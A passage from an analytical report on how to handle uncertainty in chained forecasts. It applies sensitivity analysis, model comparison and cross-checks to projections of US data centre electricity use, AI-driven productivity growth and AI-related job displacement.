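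The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the compounded one includes two changes that are in none of the four scenarios. It raises the lifetime to 5.5 years at the high end and varies training utilization between 75 and 85%. Combining only the four published changes at their extremes would give roughly 525 to 800 TWh (own arithmetic). Adding the squares of the changes instead lowers the top of that range by less than 20 TWh, because a single change accounts for nearly all of the increase. Most of the gap between 783 and 843 TWh therefore comes from the extra assumptions.

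Neither range has a probability. Smith and colleagues don't say how likely a four-year lifetime or idle power of 30% is, so readers can't tell whether 557 to 783 is a 90% interval or a 50% one.

Idle power could be higher than the 30% of rated power that the Berkeley researchers used in their stress test. Some industry experts told them it could reach 50% where operators keep servers awake to answer quickly, though a hardware architect at a chip company supported the original 20%. At 50%, with everything else unchanged, the total would be roughly 900 TWh (own calculation), well above the top of the stress test.

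### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Such tests cover few of the possible combinations of inputs. The stress test varies six inputs. If each could be low, middle or high, there would be 729 combinations, and changing one input at a time would cover only 13 of them.

They also miss *interactions*, where the effect of one input depends on another. The inference scenario has an interaction between its two inputs, idle power and inference utilization. Their effects can be separated with a few assumptions, chiefly that a busy server draws 70% of its rated power. Raising idle power alone then adds about 90 TWh, and raising inference utilization alone adds about 53 TWh (own calculation). Raising both adds 133 TWh, less than the sum of 143 TWh, because busier servers spend less time idle.

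High idle power and high utilization may not occur together. Operators who keep many servers out of sleep mode to respond quickly would have high idle power but low utilization. If that is the usual pattern, the two effects on total electricity use would partly cancel.

The tests also don't measure the effect of inputs that stayed fixed. The model assumes that training will account for about 20% of AI servers' power in 2030, down from 35% in 2024. Keeping that share at 35% would add about 60 TWh (own calculation), as much as a one-year change in lifetime. PUE doesn't vary in any of the scenarios because Smith and colleagues consider their data on it reliable.

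### Splitting the variance

An alternative is to vary all the inputs together in a simulation and work out how much of the variance each one causes. The usual measures are *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index for a factor is

variance of the average result, given the factor's value / total variance of the result

To calculate a factor's first-order index, the analyst fixes the factor at one value, lets everything else vary and averages the results, then repeats this for many values of the factor. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the result. An index of 0.4 means that learning the factor's true value would remove 40% of the variance, on average. The total index also includes variance from the factor's interactions with other factors.

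The published electricity results are enough for a rough version. A 15% cut in AI chips lowers the total by 71 TWh, so about 473 TWh must rise and fall with the number of AI chips, and the other 176 TWh must not:

total ≈ 176 + 473 × (number of chips) × (effect of lifetime) × (power per server)

Each term in brackets equals 1 in the reference case. This small copy of the model gives 523 TWh for the low end of the stress test, compared with the published 521 TWh. It also gives a 28% rise in power per server for the inference scenario, the same as Smith and colleagues report. It matches their 843 TWh at the high end only if a 5.5-year lifetime adds about 6% to the AI part.

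The table shows the result if every input is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its stress-test range (own calculation).

| Input | Range | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of AI chips | 4 to 5.5 years | 41% |
| Idle power | 20 to 30% of rated power | 27% |
| Number of AI chips | GPUs 0 to 15% fewer, custom chips 15% either way | 23% |
| Inference utilization | 20 to 30% | 9% |
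| Training utilization | 75 to 85% | under 1% |

The 90% interval is roughly 600 to 740 TWh, less than half as wide as the stress test's range. Chip lifetime contributes most to the interval, though changing it alone had less than half the effect of the inference scenario. That scenario changed two inputs at once, while the lifetime test only shortened the chips' life.

About three-quarters of the variance comes from server lifetime, idle power and utilization. Data centre operators already have records of all three for today's servers, so if the ranges are right, a few companies could narrow this forecast considerably by publishing those records.

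Variance is a poor measure when a few enormous values dominate the result. Emanuele Borgonovo's *delta* measure compares whole distributions instead. Delta is half the area between the result's probability curve and the curve when one factor is known, averaged over that factor's possible values. It is 0 if learning the factor doesn't change the curve, and it can't exceed 1.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a chain that multiplies the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In its nine scenarios, all four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts, so the study is better evidence about the method than about cybercrime.

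### Back to the productivity ranges

The variance of a pure product is easy to split among its factors on the log scale, where their variances add. For the log-uniform ranges from Aghion and Bunel, exposure accounts for 50% of the variance, the profitable share for 46% and the labour saving for 4.5%. On the original scale, the first-order indices are 46%, 42% and 4%, and interactions account for the remaining 7% or so (own calculation).

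Time saved accounts for a small share of the variance only because its range, 27 to 40%, is too narrow. With the wider range of 8 to 66%, it accounts for 63% of the variance on the log scale, while exposure and the profitable share account for less than a fifth each. The small share is therefore not a good reason for economists to stop running experiments on time saved and study exposure and profitability instead.

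The table shows, for each range, how wide the 90% interval of the product would be if one factor were known exactly. The figures are the "factor of" for that interval (own calculation).

| | Saving 0.27–0.40 | Saving 8–66% |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Exposure known exactly | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Saving known exactly | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Better evidence on time savings would therefore reduce the overall uncertainty most under the wider range and hardly at all under the narrow one. A sensitivity analysis ranks factors by the ranges the analyst gives them, so an analyst who is overconfident about a factor will find that it hardly matters and won't look for better data on it.

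Explaining why two forecasts differ is a related problem. Murray and colleagues use *Shapley values*, which average the effect of changing one factor over every order in which the factors could be changed. They show that for a product on the log scale, a factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of its ratio. Aghion and Bunel's headline forecast is about ten times Acemoglu's. Their exposure estimate is 3 times his, which accounts for 47% of the gap on the log scale. The profitable share explains 33%, the saving 17% and the labour share 3% (own calculation). Acemoglu and his critics would therefore do best to debate exposure first.

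### The input that moved

The Berkeley ranges have the same weakness as the narrow range for labour saving. They allow for 15% fewer chips, but IDC cut its forecast of US chip shipments for 2030 by as much as half between datasets. It updates its figures about every six months.

Over part of the same period, IDC's forecast of revenue from those chips rose substantially. Smith and colleagues explain that the market had shifted towards fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Part of the cut also comes from a change of unit. IDC now forecasts high-end chips as equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300, based on how much silicon each chip contains. Silicon supply limits production, and power use grows with silicon area.

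Suppose a forecaster expects 20 million chips drawing 700 watts each, then revises this to 10 million chips drawing 1,400 watts each. The total is 14 GW both times. Someone who updated the chip count but kept the old power per chip would mistakenly halve the total to 7 GW.

Errors in the number of chips and the power per chip are negatively correlated, so a range that treats them as independent will be too wide. For example, Smith and colleagues justify the scenario with 15% fewer chips partly by saying that chips may keep getting more powerful, but the scenario doesn't raise the power per chip to match. Replacing both with a single factor, the total power of the chips shipped, would be better because it is closer to what the silicon supply determines.

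*2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) gave a range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The update's figure is 464 TWh, near the middle of that range despite the large cut in chip numbers, which suggests how much the errors offset each other. The offset is only part of the explanation, because the researchers also added custom chips and lowered their assumed inference utilization in 2030 from 40% to 20%.

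That last revision was twice the change in their sensitivity test. Going back to 40% would add about 105 TWh in 2030 (own calculation). Both the old and new figures come from conversations with people in the industry, and Smith and colleagues say there is still no verifiable data on it.

### Similar methods, different totals

Other forecasts also suggest that the range for chips is too narrow. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) projected that US data centres would use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 130%, which implies a total of about 425 TWh. Smith and colleagues say that the agency's method is broadly consistent with theirs and that the gap between the two forecasts shows how sensitive such forecasts are to assumptions about shipments.

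Their 649 TWh is about 50% higher than the agency's figure. If shipments explain most of that gap, a range of 15% is far too narrow. Letting the chips' total power vary by 30% either way in the small copy of the model would raise its share of the variance from 23% to over 80% and widen the 90% interval to roughly 540 to 860 TWh (own calculation). Better data on future shipments would then narrow the range most, but analysts can base forecasts on firm orders for only six months to two years ahead.

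EPRI, a research institute that works with electricity companies, bases its projection on construction projects rather than chips. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) projects that US data centres will use 380 to 790 TWh in 2030. According to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario assumes that developers finish most of the projects under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning. The high scenario assumes that they finish all of both, plus 30% of those in early planning. The figures include cryptocurrency mining, which the Berkeley estimate leaves out.

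An error in IDC's shipment forecasts wouldn't affect a count of building projects, so agreement between a project count and a shipment-based model is stronger evidence than agreement between two models that use the same shipments. But the top of EPRI's range is twice the bottom, so most forecasts would fall inside it. EPRI also gives no probabilities, and the top of its range assumes that projects do well everywhere, while the bottom assumes that they do badly everywhere.

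The IEA's projection for electricity use by data centres worldwide in 2030 has barely changed, from 945 TWh in its 2025 estimate to 950 TWh in its 2026 estimate. The 2026 estimate put demand in 2025 at 485 TWh. IEA analysts report that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The projected total could easily change if one of these fast-moving inputs slowed down.

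The Berkeley and IEA figures are also inconsistent. The IEA's 2025 projection implies about 520 TWh outside the US. Adding Berkeley's 649 TWh for the US gives about 1,170 TWh, nearly a quarter more than the IEA's global total (own arithmetic).

### From energy to power

Companies that build power lines and power stations need figures in gigawatts, so forecasters often convert annual energy use into power. Dividing 649 TWh by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average draw of 74 GW. Any other figure in gigawatts requires one more factor, and forecasters use different ones.

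| Quantity | Extra factor | GW for 649 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Average draw | none | 74 |
| Peak draw | average is 80–90% of peak | 82–93 |
| Grid connection | average is 50% of the connection | 148 |

The *load factor* is the ratio of average to peak draw. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study that the data centre company CloudHQ paid for, puts it at 80 to 90%. Utilities' figures are at the lower end of that range. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) cites 82% for large data centres at Dominion in Virginia and 80% as Duke Energy's planning figure.

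A grid connection is larger than the peak draw because operators want spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance, and because new buildings take years to fill with servers. Smith and colleagues assume that peak draw is 50% of the connection, and say that this figure is not well documented. A range of 40 to 60% would put the connection at 123 to 185 GW (own arithmetic). This conversion alone produces a 1.5-fold spread, nearly as much as the 1.6-fold spread of the whole stress test.

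The same number of gigawatts often means different things in different estimates. Shehabi and colleagues converted their range of 325–580 TWh for 2028 into 74–132 GW, also assuming 50% utilisation. Their 74 GW is the grid connection for 325 TWh, while the 74 GW above is the average draw for twice as much electricity. Blanford and colleagues also give a figure of 132 GW, but it is the rated capacity of computing equipment in EPRI's high scenario for 2030.

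Scott (2026), in *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, gives 94 GW for the same EPRI scenario, close to the scenario's average draw of 90 GW (own arithmetic). The EPRI scenario has higher electricity use than Berkeley's, 790 TWh against 649, but comparing Scott's 94 GW with Berkeley's 148 GW would suggest that Berkeley expected much more demand.

The conversion factor also depends on the energy estimate. In the scenario with higher inference power, data centres use 782 TWh but contain the same equipment, so Smith and colleagues leave the grid connection at 148 GW. The average draw rises from 50% of the connection to about 60% (own arithmetic). Converting 782 TWh at the usual 50% would overstate the connection by about 30 GW. The size of the connection depends mainly on the number of chips and how long they last, so idle power and utilization hardly matter to a grid planner.

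## When multiplying is the wrong model: productivity and job losses

Ranges on the factors don't cover structural uncertainty, which is doubt about the formula itself. The best test for it is to change the formula, keep the same data and see how much the answer changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did this with its own productivity estimate and got answers ranging from 0.6 to about 5 percentage points a year.

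### Anthropic's 1.8 points

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, calculated how much the Claude models of late 2025 could add to US labour productivity growth:

1. They took 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long a professional would need for each task without AI, and how long the user had taken with it.
2. They matched the conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database and took the median times for each task. The typical saving was about 80%.
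3. They turned each saving into a logarithm. An 80% saving means working five times as fast, and ln 5 is 1.61.
4. They gave every task that didn't appear in the conversations a gain of zero.
5. They weighted each task by the share of an occupation's time it takes up (another of Claude's estimates) and by the occupation's share of US wages, and added up the results.
6. They spread the total over ten years.

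This gives 1.8 percentage points a year, which would double the average growth rate since 2019. If every task had the typical 80% saving, the tasks in the conversations would account for about 11% of US wages (own arithmetic). The equivalent figure in Acemoglu's chain is 4.6%.

Tamkin and McCrory write that the figure "isn't a prediction of the future". They calculated it by assuming that everyone in the US who does these tasks will use AI for them within ten years, and that AI will not improve in the meantime. It also leaves out the time people spend checking and finishing the work after the conversation ends. Anthropic lists further omissions, including firms reorganising around AI and AI speeding up science.

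Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it used that product to make the estimates. Claude's estimates were consistent when the researchers reworded the question, but that doesn't make them accurate. A better test compared its estimates with recorded completion times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, but the test covered only the time needed without AI. Nobody has checked the time with AI, and the 80% saving is far larger than most controlled trials have found.

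If an analyst had responded by putting a range of 70 to 90% on the saving, the result would have been 1.3 to 2.6 points a year (own arithmetic). Most of the figures Anthropic got by changing the formula are below that range.

### Changing the formula

Two months later, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation with a million conversations from the chat app and a million records from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. It then multiplied each task's gain by the share of attempts that succeeded (again as judged by Claude) and accounted for how tasks that AI can't speed up can hold back the rest of a job. The table gives Anthropic's results in percentage points a year.

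| Version | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| With success rates | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| With bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| With bottlenecks and success rates | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers can switch to the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Original formula, counting rarer tasks | about 5 | – |

The last row comes from a footnote. A larger sample includes more rare tasks, and the original formula treats each one as a task that AI speeds up across the whole economy. The researchers therefore counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations in the million, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced the November result. This means the match between the two 1.8s doesn't support either estimate. Lowering the cut-off to 15 conversations nearly triples the estimate.

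The success adjustment favors AI because it reduces the gain in proportion to the failures without subtracting the time people lose on failed attempts. Anthropic defends the adjustment by assuming that a task has many parts and that people use AI only on the parts where it works.

Multiplying the two changes also overstates their combined effect. Success rates cut the chat figure by a third and bottlenecks halve it, so multiplying gives 1.8 × 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.6, but the combined calculation gives 0.8. For the API, multiplying gives 0.4 instead of 0.6 (own arithmetic). Once the slow tasks limit overall speed, extra speed on the fast ones adds little, so losing some of it makes little difference.

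### The elasticity of substitution

The bottleneck calculation depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, people need the tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame. Above 1, people can largely replace one task with another. Anthropic combines the tasks within each occupation with the formula

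speedup of the job = (sum of time share × task speedup^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the original method of summing weighted logarithms, which is also how Hulten's theorem combines small gains. The original 1.8 is therefore based on an elasticity of 1. The bottleneck rows use 0.5 and the more optimistic row uses 1.5.

Suppose a worker spends half the day on tasks that AI makes five times as fast, and half on tasks it doesn't affect. The table shows the worker's output as a multiple of output without AI (own calculation). In the middle column, the worker keeps spending half the day on each kind of task. In the last column, the worker divides the day to produce as much as possible, which replaces ρ with σ − 1 in the formula.

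| σ | Hours stay the same | Hours can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

The middle column uses Anthropic's formula. For any mix of tasks, its result at an elasticity of 0.5 equals the result at zero when workers can move their hours. So if workers can freely move the hours they save, Anthropic's 0.9 for the chat app is the lowest estimate its data allow, even if the tasks can't replace each other at all. If workers can't move their hours, a lower elasticity would take the estimate below 0.9. Most forecasters don't state which they assume.

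### From code to software

Software development is the best place to test whether faster tasks lead to more output, because programmers use AI heavily and the later stages of their work leave public records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

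Using every kind of tool raised the number of *commits* (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of *releases* (finished versions packaged for users) by 30%.

The table breaks this down for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and supervised agents, which edit files while the developer watches. The figures are percentage increases about half a year after adoption. A *pull request* is a request for colleagues to review and accept a change.

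| Stage | Autocomplete | Autocomplete, fitted formula | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 228 (input) | 741 |
| Files | 51 | 54 | 187 |
| Commits | 36 | 30 | 109 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 19 | 65 |
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 26 |
| Releases | 10 | 9 | 20 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of formula that Anthropic uses. At each stage, developers combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, such as reviewing and testing. An elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage fit the autocomplete figures best. The third column applies those two numbers to the 228% increase in code (own calculation).

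With these numbers, even a tool that wrote unlimited code at no cost would raise releases by only about 9% (own calculation), no more than autocomplete does. Supervised agents raise releases by more because they also help with the later stages. A forecaster who multiplied the gain in code by programmers' share of the economy would therefore greatly overstate the gain in software.

The 0.25 is rough because Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five data points, and they describe the result as suggestive. The calculation also holds developers' effort at each stage fixed, as in the middle column of the toy table. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer advises firms to move people to the final stages, where the bottlenecks are. If firms do that, the gain in releases should grow.

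The study didn't assign tools at random, and people may adopt a tool when they are about to get busy. As a check, the researchers looked at Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% for supervised agents. The gain in releases is less certain. It was 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of GitHub's and OpenAI's supervised agents. Release counts also don't measure improvements in what each release contains.

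Sales figures would settle that, but app stores publish only counts of ratings and downloads. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or people just don't find them.

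### Bottlenecks between industries

Bottlenecks can also arise between industries. If AI makes legal work much cheaper but does nothing for plumbing, people will spend a larger share of their money on plumbing, and growth will depend more on the industry that isn't improving. Economists call this the *Baumol effect*, and multiplying average factors together leaves it out.

In the model behind the OECD's forecast, Filippucci and colleagues still multiply exposure, adoption and task gains within each industry, but then add up three effects. These are the direct gain in each industry, the benefit to industries whose inputs get cheaper because their suppliers improved, and the Baumol effect, which is negative when people can't easily replace one industry's output with another's.

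The same mathematics applies to industries as to tasks within a job. Take two industries of equal size, and suppose AI doubles output per hour in one of them. With an elasticity of 1, output per hour in the whole economy rises by 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by 37% if workers can change industries and by 33% if they can't. With an elasticity of 0.2, the figures are 35% and 17% (own calculation).

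Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"* shows why moving workers into the slower industry helps, even though the usual way of splitting up productivity growth counts the move as a loss. If workers stayed in the faster industry, its prices would have to fall further to sell the extra output, and that fall would outweigh the apparent benefit of keeping them there.

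In the 2026 version of the model, Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect is small if buyers can substitute easily enough or if workers and capital can move freely. Over ten years many workers will change industries, so bottlenecks between industries probably matter less than bottlenecks within jobs.

### Job losses: a factor that can be negative

A chained estimate of job losses usually has four factors:

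jobs lost = share of work exposed × share of that where firms adopt AI × share of those jobs replaced rather than assisted × share of replaced workers not reabsorbed

With invented numbers, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2% of jobs lost. Unlike the others, the last factor isn't really a share, because it is negative if AI leads firms to create more jobs than it replaces. If it ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, the result ranges from a 0.6% gain in jobs to a 3% loss.

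The logarithm methods don't work for a factor that can be zero or negative, because those values have no real logarithm. Such a factor has no log standard deviation and can't be lognormal. Goodman's exact variance formula and simulation still work.

Suppose the last factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5, and the product of the other three has a median of 6% and is uncertain by a factor of 2. The last factor then accounts for about 70% of the variance, and the chance that AI adds jobs is one in six (own calculation). Better estimates of the other factors, such as exposure, wouldn't change that chance, because only the last factor determines whether AI adds or removes jobs.

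A forecaster can avoid some confusion by writing the last factor as a subtraction, jobs replaced minus jobs created, which makes it clear that the estimate is the difference between two uncertain numbers.

The third factor often depends on a cut-off. According to Matuschak's notes, *Will generative AI cause catastrophic economic dislocation?*, Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could automate 25% of US work. The forecast counted an occupation as replaced if AI could do at least half of its tasks, weighted by importance and complexity, and as assisted if AI could do 10 to 49%. Under that rule, a small error in rating an occupation's tasks can move all its workers from one group to the other.

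Neil Thompson of MIT thinks such chains also omit the step of getting AI the right information for a task. He said on a Goldman Sachs podcast in June 2026 that this is often hard. For example, a system that gives medical advice needs access to private records. A range on exposure or adoption allows for this only if the analyst considered it when setting the range.

### Goldman Sachs's forecasts

Goldman Sachs's later forecasts use a shorter chain, which multiplies the expected productivity gain by the number of workers displaced per unit of gain in the past. In *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025), the bank forecast that AI would raise labour productivity by about 15% and displace 6 to 7% of US workers, and that unemployment would rise by half a percentage point during the transition. Its displacement estimate ranged from 3 to 14% under different assumptions, but it gave no probabilities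 for either figure.

In June 2026 the bank's economist Joseph Briggs raised the estimate to 9%, or 15 million workers. The expected productivity gain was still 15%, the same as when Fortune (2026) reported the 6 to 7% figure in January. The increase therefore came entirely from the share of workers displaced per 1% gain in productivity, which rose from about 0.43 to 0.6 percentage points (own arithmetic). Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* puts that factor at about half a percentage point, which would give 7.5% instead of 9%. The article attributes the new figure to a broader method that counts everyone whom automation pushes out of a job, not only those who become unemployed.

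The 15 million are workers who have to change jobs. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026) described this as a loss of jobs, but Briggs expects the economy to reabsorb all of these workers in the long run. The headline is equivalent to setting the last factor in the four-factor chain to 1, whereas Briggs sets it to 0.

Briggs argues that the US creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys 29 million, so a 5% rise in job creation would be enough to absorb 15 million displaced workers over ten years. The arithmetic is right, because 5% of 30 million is 1.5 million a year. But the result is fragile, because nobody can forecast job creation over a decade to within one percentage point. A 4% rise would leave 3 million of those workers without new jobs, and a 6% rise would create 3 million more jobs than needed (own arithmetic).

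On the same podcast, Acemoglu doubted that new jobs would make up for those lost. He said that no economic law makes the two match, and that job creation for workers without a college degree has mostly fallen short of job destruction since the late 1970s. He expects net job losses within five years, but smaller than 2 to 4%.

### What layoff counts can test

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and late 2026. Only about 1,200 of them came in October, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). If AI displaced 15 million workers evenly over ten years, it would displace 125,000 a month (own arithmetic).

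That comparison can rule out a forecast that companies would already be blaming AI for millions of layoffs, but not Goldman Sachs's forecast, because the bank expects most of the effect later. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the bank calls the wave delayed and expects the "low-hire, low-fire" job market to last another year.

The count is also a poor measure of displacement. It depends on the reasons companies give, and a company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, notes that the bank has not shown how it counts AI layoffs. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out jobs that firms never fill. Briggs estimated in June that AI was reducing monthly job growth by 10,000 to 15,000, two to three times the average of about 5,000 AI layoffs a month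 (own arithmetic). Faisal also cites a Stanford study that found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the 208,000 layoffs with 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. The two figures aren't comparable, so the difference of 111,000 isn't the number of jobs AI has added. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) describes the layoffs as announced cuts and counts the construction jobs from 2022, before the layoff count starts. Many of the people who lost office jobs also can't do electrical work. Neither number is an estimate of the fourth factor.

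### When one factor changes another

When we multiply factors, we assume that changing one doesn't change the others. Feedback breaks this assumption. If AI reduces the labour needed to make a product, the product gets cheaper and people buy more of it, which brings back some of the work.

The size of the effect depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, written ε, which is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in proportion to the labour needed, then

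new employment / old employment = (new labour per unit / old labour per unit)^(1 − ε)

Suppose AI cuts the labour needed per unit of output by 30%. Employment then falls by 16% if the demand elasticity is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 20% if it is 1.5 (own arithmetic). A chained estimate that leaves out the response of demand gives a 30% loss in all three cases.

In Thompson's real-world example, satellite navigation automated the hardest part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the routes. More people could then do the work, wages fell, and there are now many more drivers. Spell-checkers had the opposite effect on proofreaders because they automated the easy part of the job, and there are now fewer proofreaders, who earn more. Both changes would look the same in a chain that records only the share of tasks automated, and a count of jobs would not show the change in pay.

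The same applies to electricity use. More efficient chips use less energy per prompt, but they also make prompts cheaper, so people send more (the *rebound effect*). If the price of a prompt fell in proportion to its energy use, halving the energy per prompt would cut the toy chatbot's electricity use by 29% with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and raise it by 41% with one of 1.5 (own arithmetic).

The price usually falls by less than that, because electricity is only part of the cost. If it is 10% of the cost of a prompt, halving the energy lowers the price by 5%, and even with an elasticity of 1.5 total electricity use falls by 46% (own arithmetic, invented numbers). Efficiency raises electricity use only if the new chips also provide more computing per dollar, which they usually do. The IEA found that the energy per AI task is falling at least tenfold a year while total use keeps growing. This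 is consistent with a large rebound but doesn't prove one, because people might have sent many more prompts at the old price too.

A simulation can include feedback by calculating the second factor from the first in every draw, with the elasticity as another uncertain input. This can change which data are worth collecting. For example, in the simple version where price follows energy use, the energy per prompt has no effect on the total if the elasticity is exactly 1.

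### Using several models

More data on the factors won't show which formula is right, so the practical remedy is to use several formulas and compare the results. The table lists estimates for the US in percentage points of annual labour productivity growth, except Arnon's, which is for TFP and GDP.

| Source | How the parts combine | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and McCrory | multiply within tasks, then add | 1.8 |
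| Appel and colleagues | success rates and bottlenecks within jobs | 0.6–0.8 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | industries that buy from each other | 0.4–0.9 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | the same approach, three scenarios | 0.4–1.3 |
| Arnon | multiply, with adoption rising over time | about 0.15 |

The 2025 range comes from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), which projects gains up to 50% smaller in several other rich countries. Arnon estimates a total gain of 1.5% over the ten years to 2035.

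An analyst who wants one range should weight the models instead of averaging their answers. Each draw in a simulation picks a model at random, favouring better-supported ones, and then draws that model's inputs. Anthropic's chat figures before the success adjustment are 0.9 with bottlenecks, 1.8 without and 2.2 with easy substitution. Demirer's results favour bottlenecks, so weights of 60, 30 and 10% seem reasonable. If the inputs make each model's result uncertain by a factor of 2, the median is 1.2 and the 90% interval is 0.5 to 3.1. The original formula alone would give a median of 1.8 and an interval of 0.9 to 3.6 (own calculation).

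The weights are a matter of judgement, and anyone who disagrees can change them and rerun the simulation. The larger problem is that weights can only divide the probability among existing models. All the models in the table measure how much faster people do existing work, and none includes the faster research and new products that Acemoglu also left out. A forecast should list these omissions next to its range, with the likely direction of each. Faster research would push growth above the range. Time spent checking AI's work would lower growth, and only Appel and colleagues partly account for this.

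## Checking an estimate against outcomes and reporting it

An analyst can test a chained estimate before the outcome is known by calculating the same quantity from different inputs, and afterwards by comparing the outcome with the published range. Data centre electricity use suits both tests because several firms forecast it by different methods and revise their figures often.

### A second route to the same number

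BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts that US data centres will have 118 GW of capacity in 2030, up from about 47 GW at the end of 2025. BloombergNEF's analysts count the announced projects that they expect developers to finish. They also made a second estimate from expected AI chip sales, assuming that only chip supply limits construction. According to Utility Dive (2026), the chip-based estimate is 42 GW higher for 2030, or about 160 GW, and 63 GW higher for 2033.

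When two routes disagree, either an input to one of them is wrong or some limit will keep the larger figure from being reached. Analysts can't tell which from the size of the gap. BloombergNEF blames a shortage of energy and treats the chip-based figure as an upper bound. It says the gap could close if operators replace old chips sooner, more chips go abroad, companies buy fewer chips than expected, or developers build at unprecedented speed. Analysts can watch for all four over the next few years.

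A third way to check a forecast is to compare it with how fast the electricity grid can connect data centres. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data centres in a year. At 10 GW a year, the total would grow from 47 GW in 2025 to 97 GW in 2030 and 147 GW in 2035 (own arithmetic), while the project-based forecast is 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Gas plants on the data centres' own sites would have to supply the difference, about 48 GW by 2035. Companies have announced 124 GW of such plants, but the analysts could find a start date for only 69 GW (56%). Unless the grid connects data centres faster, about 70% of that 69 GW would have to open to reach the 2035 forecast (own arithmetic).

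The 63 GW gap also needs checking, because it implies an odd jump in the project-based forecast's growth. Subtracting the gap from the chip-based figure of 207 GW for 2033 leaves 144 GW for the project-based forecast, which would then grow by about 9 GW a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 25 GW a year for the next two years (own arithmetic). BloombergNEF describes the 207 GW as capacity added since 2023, while Utility Dive describes it as total demand. The jump mostly disappears if both the 207 GW and the 144 GW exclude capacity that already existed in 2023.

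### A chip check that pointed the other way

A year earlier, London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) compared forecasts with chip supply and found the opposite mismatch. The consultancy did the work for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which worries that ordinary customers will pay for power plants that data centres never use. The calculation has four steps:

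1. Add up the data centre forecasts of grid operators and utilities in areas with 77% of US electricity capacity, taking the low case where there are several. Demand grows by 57 GW from 2025 to 2030.
2. Estimate the power that each new AI chip needs, including its share of cooling, storage and networking. This rises from about 1,500 watts to 1,750 watts.
3. Divide the growth in demand by the power per chip. The US would need an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.
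4. Compare that with world production, which grows from 3.85 million chips in 2023 to 7.9 million in 2030.

The US would need about 90% of the world's new AI chips, though it accounts for just under half of demand today. London Economics International concluded that developers must be asking for more connections than they plan to use.

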